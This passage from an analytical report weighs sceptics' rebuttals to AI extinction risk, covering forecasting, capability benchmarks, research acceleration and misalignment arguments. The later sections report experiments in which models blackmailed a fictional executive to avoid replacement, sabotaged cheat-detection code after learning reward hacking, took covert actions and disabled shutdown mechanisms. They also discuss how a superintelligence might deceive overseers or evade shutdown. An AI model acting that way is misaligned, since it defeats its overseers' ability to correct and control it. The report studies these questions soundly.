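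Breaking the question into steps lets a critic see where she disagrees. The argument has the form of a deduction, but the probability of each step is Carlsmith's judgement and doesn't come from a tested theory. The result is also sensitive to small changes in those probabilities. Lowering all six by ten percentage points gives a product of 1.6%, while raising them by ten, with the last capped at 100%, gives almost 13%.

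Others reply that people can forecast one-off events by judgement. Some forecasters have done well on hundreds of questions about elections, wars and economies, none of which repeats exactly. That is good evidence of their skill at questions that resolve within a year or two and often have the answer "yes". It is much weaker evidence of their skill at forecasting rare disasters. Even if a forecaster is right to give each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is a 5% chance that none of them happens. Checking whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk therefore takes hundreds of such questions, and extinction would be a single question that nobody could score afterwards.

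AI specialists also disagree with good forecasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. Nobody knows whether knowledge of AI or a better forecasting record matters more here.

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics argue that governments can't ignore estimates of AI risk, because any decision implies some view of the risk. A government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if it were small. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. A government can adopt those without agreeing on a probability. This works for measures with little downside, but it offers no guidance on a ten-year delay to AI development,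 which would be a terrible mistake if the risk is negligible and might save everyone if it's large. In practice their rule would reject the delay, so it favours those who want to continue development.

They seem right that a government shouldn't change its plans because a survey median moved from 5% to 10%. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so they haven't shown that the danger is a phantom, and they don't claim to have. The surveys are still good evidence about opinion. Even with a strong bias towards worried respondents, about a third of the researchers would be giving extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance, so more than a few eccentrics and company publicists take the danger seriously.

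Space agencies already had rules for what to do when the asteroid 2024 YR4 was discovered. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification when the chance of an impact reaches 1%, according to its final notice on the asteroid (2025). A separate group coordinates the international response to any asteroid wider than 50 metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. On 3 February 2025, with the asteroid close to both limits, ESA reported that the group had decided to keep monitoring it before taking further action. A 1% threshold for AI would be useless at present, because the superforecasters would say AI hadn't reached it and the researchers would say AI had passed it long ago. To agree in advance on when to act, governments would need a threshold based on something they can all measure.

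## The rebuttal that such AI is too far off to worry about

Governments that want a measurable threshold can already measure what AI systems are able to do. The same measurements test a common reason for not worrying, which is that dangerous AI is still a long way off. The argument runs:

1. Today's methods lack something essential to human-level intelligence.
2. Researchers will need decades to supply it.
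3. Until then, work on the danger is wasted or aimed at the wrong kind of machine.

This rebuttal depends mostly on the claim that such AI is decades away. Even if today's methods lack something essential, a researcher could supply it within a year. And as Russell's asteroid example shows, whether early work is wasted depends on how long the preparation takes.

### What the sceptics think is missing

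LeCun thinks language models lack an internal model of the physical world, which they would need to predict the effects of their actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, points to their lack of continual learning. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, he complains that you can't tell an AI agent something and expect it to remember. He also expects reliability to improve slowly. When he worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, getting from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much effort as getting to 90%, and so did each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

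In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus also emphasizes reliability, objecting that a celebrated graph of AI progress counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. He attributes much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification programs, that developers have attached to language models. That is a reason to doubt that larger models alone will reach AGI, but it also suggests that developers can supply what the models lack fairly quickly by attaching more tools.

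The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks machines lack a sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies can't teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work, because video doesn't record what the hands felt. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

Only Brooks's forecast clearly spans decades. Karpathy's forecast of ten years counts as sceptical among AI developers, but it's only half the preparation time in the asteroid example. Brooks's objection also matters mainly for definitions of AGI that include physical work, because an AI wouldn't need hands to do research, write software and give orders to people.

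### What the tests measure

The graph that Marcus criticizes comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

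*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to measure its horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

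*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer tasks that METR has since added. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the length of task AI can finish. A 40-hour week is 600 times as long as the four-minute tasks GPT-4 could finish. That means task length has doubled about every four and a half months since 2023, which is only a little slower than the rate Faisal gives.

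The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing models that took different tests. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The points mean little by themselves, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. Epoch finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, which by this rule is a doubling roughly every 4.3 months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch's index and METR's horizon therefore show a similar pace of progress, though both rely on tasks with clear answers.

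ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what Karpathy says is missing. An AI system plays small, unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 30% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from the standard software that connects every model to the games, so it is the one to compare with other models' results. For the higher score, Astra used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory during a long game.

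The higher score is partly due to software around the model, but anyone who wants a capable system will use such software, so that score is a better guide to what OpenAI can build. Neither score shows continual learning in Karpathy's sense, because working out one game doesn't leave the model permanently better at the next.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the set after an audit that led it to fix errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors make small differences between scores unreliable, but they can't explain a rise from about 5% to nearly 100%.

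### Why good scores may not carry over

All these tests have answers that a computer can check. Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where checking is automatic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts coding and mathematics with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm. AI could therefore improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to test.

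When METR published its first graph, it acknowledged that its tasks differed from ordinary work in other ways. They didn't involve dealing with other agents, rarely limited resources and rarely punished a mistake. Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

METR tried to narrow this gap in its November update by including tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support the sceptics better than any general complaint about benchmarks, because they come from the same organization and the same generation of models as the week-long tasks.

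### The gap between half the time and nearly always

Measurements support Marcus's point about reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If METR's curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, Opus 4.5 would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. This is an extrapolation, because METR hasn't published horizons at 95%.

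How much the gap matters depends on what happens when the AI fails. An AI that books surgery or manages payroll has to be right nearly every time. But if an AI has a 50% chance of breaking into a computer network on each attempt, and nobody stops it after the first, it has a 94% chance of getting in at least once in four independent attempts. Low reliability is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will soon do most jobs than to doubt that it could do harm.

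### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed without human help on tasks from its own researchers. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam, a technology writer, uses data like these to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

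Part of this gap arises because, as Naam explains, METR's task lengths are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a gap of only three or four times. Even if the gap stayed at 33 times, it would do little to support the claim that AGI is decades away, because 33 times is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months.

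Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% length rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. METR's formula can show how that could happen. This table applies it to OpenAI's published rates, treating the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
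| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two success rates are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% lengths lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the October estimate agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. By these estimates, the 50% length doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% length barely changed. The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while remaining almost as likely to fail at short ones. If so, METR's chart reflects a real trend, but Naam is right that it isn't a trend in dependability.

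The rates also have problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, explains that an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded and that the analysis left out uncertain outcomes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rates exaggerate progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents are bad at, but understate it if growing trust led them to hand over harder ones.

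Performance also varies greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing software to run finished models. Help with monitoring is useful to a busy researcher, but monitoring isn't the research skill that people usually think AI lacks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could carry out whole research projects, using the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and these judges already had their own answers in mind. Still, the agents failed at the research rather than the programming, as the sceptics would have predicted.

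METR also compared the cost of AI and human research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed takes a human contributor about $2,500 worth of effort. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Even the best model was cheaper than a person only up to a budget of about $3,300. The test was hard because 78 previous records had left few easy improvements, but it resembles the stage at which further progress in AI has to come from new ideas.

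### How much AI speeds up AI research

The companies' own figures are more dramatic. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though these figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

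These figures measure work, not progress. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions came from the team that handles pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Some of its members had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

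Until recently, Anthropic's public position gave sceptics some support. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

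METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks is around twice what it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that.

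The doubling is not settled, for several reasons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found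 most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls. Users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They could still be compatible with a doubling of overall speed, because of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast.

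A doubling of the pace matters for the sceptics' second premise even if the pace rises no further. If AGI was 30 years away at the pace of 2024, it would be 15 years away at twice that pace. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic has doubled its speed at well-specified tasks, and that finding whatever AGI still lacks may not be such a task. Nobody has measured how fast researchers are progressing towards it.

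### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters use the word for different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another with stricter tests. These are the median dates, together with the one from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024:

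| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

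The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then.

The forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor record on AI. In the 2022 tournament that produced the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%, participants also predicted how AI would do on several tests. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Across four such questions, the institute later found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters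 did worse despite their better general record. This weakens the case for trusting their dates, though it doesn't show that the superforecasters' extinction estimate was also too low, since they could be wrong about speed and right about danger.

AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. Their date for machines doing every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. Forecasters who were right on average wouldn't keep revising in the same direction, though there have been only three surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

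People who expected fast progress have also misjudged its pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, AI would surpass the best programmers about a year late, in early 2028. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's own estimate for AGI was "around 2030".

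The evidence since then is mixed. Naam finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that METR's doubling puts the speed of research several months ahead of the scenario. So *AI 2027* overestimated what AI could do unaided and, if METR is right, slightly underestimated how much it would help the people using it.

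### Far off in which sense

The claim that human-level AI is certainly decades away has become much harder to defend. Anyone who makes it has to explain why forecasters who expected slow progress were repeatedly surprised, and why scores on a test of learning in unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months. Even the cautious panel's date of 2050 leaves little time. If safety research needs the 20 years assumed in the asteroid example, AGI in 2050 would leave four years to spare. The panel also thinks that if AGI comes this century, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after.

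The sceptics have a stronger case when they deny that AGI is only a year or two away. Agents still fail at a fifth of real tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and METR's staff couldn't use any of the evaluations that AI designed for them. This is enough for Marcus to reject Coxon's fear of extinction by 2030 as premature, though his confidence depends on AI's judgment and reliability improving more slowly than its mathematics did. METR has only just begun to test judgment, so it can't yet measure how fast that is changing.

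## The rebuttal that capable AI would not harm people or could be stopped

Someone can expect human-level AI within ten years and still see no reason to fear it. She may think it would have no motive to harm anyone, or that people would stop it if it tried. She would be answering an argument with four premises:

1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal.
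2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, which are things that help with nearly everything else, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.
3. Training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
4. A capable enough system could prevail over people who tried to stop it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out much the same argument and add an intelligence explosion to explain how a system would become strong enough to prevail. The argument needs all four premises. For example, if training always instilled the intended goals, it wouldn't matter that other goals were possible.

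### Would intelligence bring good goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent. Russell credits the idea to the philosopher David Hume and illustrates it with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver, he says, won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that this holds for a superintelligence. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she couldn't believe such a system wouldn't care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replies that the program could understand those problems and still carry on, because its goals would not include avoiding them.

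In 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first is the ability to surpass people at everything, including reflecting on which goals are worth having. The second is narrower, the skill of reaching goals already set, and they argued that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for this kind of intelligence. But a system that reflects on its goals has to judge them by some standard, and its existing goals may be the only standard it has. It could then understand every argument for a different goal without adopting it.

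The thesis is probably true, but it is only about what is possible. Developers don't choose goals at random, and language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people express ordinary human values.

### Would it want power?

Pinker thinks that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". LeCun similarly says that AI won't have destructive emotions, such as an instinct for self-preservation, "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell answers that a machine doesn't need a built-in fear of death to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

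Russell made this point in a public exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. His first point limits how long the robot would resist, but it doesn't show that the robot would behave well before it delivered the coffee.

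Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of Russell's point in 2021. Suppose a system can either shut down or keep running and reach any one of three outcomes. If you assign values to the four possibilities at random, shutting down will be the best one only a quarter of the time. With 99 outcomes to choose from, it will be best only 1% of the time. For most goals, then, the best plan keeps the system running and its options open.

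Thorstad objects that even if many systems would seek some power, it doesn't follow that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money and good health because these help with almost everything else, but very few try to overthrow a government. The theorem is also about the best possible plan for a randomly chosen goal, whereas real systems get their goals from training and follow imperfect plans.

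Defenders of the argument reply that people stop at moderate amounts of power partly because other people resist them and partly because they get tired or have other interests. A machine might have none of these limits, so even a modest goal could lead it to gather more resources to be a little surer of success. That is possible, but the machine would have to consider a tiny gain in certainty worth everything it must do to get it. Thorstad seems right that instrumental goals alone don't make catastrophe likely. The danger depends on which goals training produces and how single-mindedly a system pursues them.

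### Would training produce the wrong goals?

Even if developers avoid King Midas's mistake of choosing a goal with disastrous consequences, training might not instil the goal they chose. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming examines a counting argument for expecting this. A scheming AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A huge number of goals would give a system a reason to scheme, since misbehaving would lead developers to change it, but only a few goals are what developers want. A system that behaves well in training therefore seems more likely to be scheming than to have a goal its developers want.

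Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs, and sees the correct answers for 1,000 of them in training. About 16.8 million rules (2 to the power of 24) fit those thousand answers, and only one is also right about the other 24. If each of these rules were equally likely, the network would almost certainly learn a wrong one. In practice, networks often do well on inputs they haven't seen, because training favours some rules over others, particularly simple ones.

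Defenders of the counting argument answer that they never meant to treat every goal as equally likely, and that goals training reaches easily should count for more. But then they have to show that training easily reaches bad goals, which counting can't do. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter in favour of the optimists either, since "get a high score" may be simpler than "do what the developers meant". Belrose and Pope's objection defeats the claim that a wrong goal is almost certain, but experiments are still needed to find out how easily training reaches one.

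Anthropic published one such experiment in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

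### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, is the best-known test of whether models would act against the people they work for. Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

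The team then varied the story. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have had the same goals. When the team removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, the behaviour almost disappeared. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

These rates don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary work. The team had deliberately left the model with few other ways to avoid replacement, and putting both a threat and a secret in its inbox made blackmail an obvious option. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognize a test, good laboratory results are less reassuring. At the time, Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real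 use.

### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticized this field of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported striking individual conversations, but many of their claims failed under closer study. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, rewatched the recordings and found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or signing to get food.

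Summerfield's team saw the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, which relied too much on anecdotes, often had no control condition or clear hypothesis, and described models in words that assume human motives. Some experimenters had also told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then reported that it did. Such a result isn't evidence that the model would scheme without that instruction.

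This criticism applies only partly to the blackmail study, which ran its main scenario many times on each model and included control conditions. But the scenario was as contrived as any that Summerfield's team criticized, and a model trained on thrillers might just have been continuing the scenario as if it were one.

Several later studies meet more of their demands. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. Identifying these actions requires no theory of the model's motives. The two organizations compared models on 26 tests before and after training meant to discourage covert actions, and the rate in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this belief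 itself reduced covert actions, so the true improvement was probably smaller than the measured one. Anthropic's cheating experiment answers a different part of the critique, because the model learned to cheat on real training tasks and nobody told it to play a role.

### Do better models fail on purpose or at random?

If AI goes wrong by pursuing a bad goal, its mistakes should all point in the same direction. If it goes wrong by becoming confused, they should be scattered. Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

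error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when you average a model's answers, and variance is how much those answers differ between attempts. The team defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Their tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about the models' own preferences.

The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks but less coherent on several hard ones. Hägele's team concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody chose.

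This is evidence against the idea that machines become more single-minded as they become more intelligent, but it is limited in two ways. First, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has 5 of each. The larger model's incoherence is 50% instead of 20%, although it is more accurate and more consistent. Second, most of the tests measured mistakes, which may not show whether a model is pursuing a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time isn't pursuing one, and a model that is might take a different route to its goal on each attempt.

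### Could people switch it off?

Many AI researchers reply that people can always switch the machine off. Alan Turing raised this possibility, but without much confidence in it. Russell thinks a superintelligent system would already have considered the off switch and taken steps to protect itself. He compares relying on the switch to trying to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

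His comparison assumes that the machine has a fixed objective and is already far more capable than we are. Russell himself wants to build machines without a fixed objective. In 2017 he and three colleagues analysed a simple game in which a machine is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that its plan will gain her 10 points and a 30% chance that it will lose her 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth 4 points on average. If it waits and lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 7 because she avoids the losses. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason disappears if it becomes certain of what she wants, and weakens if she often makes mistakes.

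Nobody trains today's models this way, but researchers have tested whether the models allow themselves to be shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some disabled the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the two researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

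Palisade then ran a much larger study with many wordings of the instructions, and the results depended heavily on which one it used. Under some, a model interfered in up to 97% of runs. Clearer instructions reduced the interference but didn't stop it in every model. Summerfield's team had asked for this kind of science, with a rival explanation, a test of it and a larger replication. The exchange suggests that much of the apparent self-preservation was an attempt to finish the job, which is also Russell's explanation of why a machine would resist.

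### The checkpoints before extinction

Even a machine that nobody could switch off would not easily kill everyone. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and asks how it could cause human extinction. When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting and overconsumption, or changing the environment. They don't think superior intelligence determines which species survives. Plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, and many of the animals that died out were more intelligent than plants.

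They argue that AI can't do any of these things by itself. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran every mine, power station, chip factory and shipping route, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. A superintelligence could kill huge numbers of people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments can refuse. Each move towards a fully automated economy or autonomous weapons would warn people that the danger was becoming real and give them a chance to intervene.

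Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints: whether people build a superintelligence at all, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and are able to shut it down. They trace the shortest version to Pinker, whose advice about a malevolent and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to kill them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he worried mainly about people misusing it.

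Swoboda's team has little confidence in the checkpoints that come after someone builds a superintelligence. Such a system could make money on financial markets and use it to buy resources, impersonate people, or break into military networks. It might also copy itself to many places, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

They see more promise in stopping a dangerous AI before anyone builds it. But people would have to recognize the danger in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities can appear without warning, and the tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Some companies have since paused part of their work for a few weeks, which makes the 2023 example less discouraging.

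Having many checkpoints is reassuring only if they fail independently. If five checkpoints each have a 20% chance of failing independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.03%. But if there's a 10% chance that a system could deceive the people in charge of every checkpoint, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%, however many you add. Swoboda's objection amounts to saying that a superintelligence could make all the checkpoints fail together.

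Their reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning. It is much weaker against a system that is brilliant at software but mediocre at politics. An AI also can't mine copper by trading shares or breaking into networks, so Richards and colleagues are still right that it would need people for a long time. But it could need people without obeying them, just as a farmer depends on her cattle and still decides what happens to them. The dependence argument is a good reason to doubt that extinction would come quickly, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge.

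### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sceptics could say that all the evidence of misaligned behaviour came from invented scenarios until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In November 2025, El Louadi had written that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" or lethal misalignment, and that the rate of catastrophic failures had fallen year after year.

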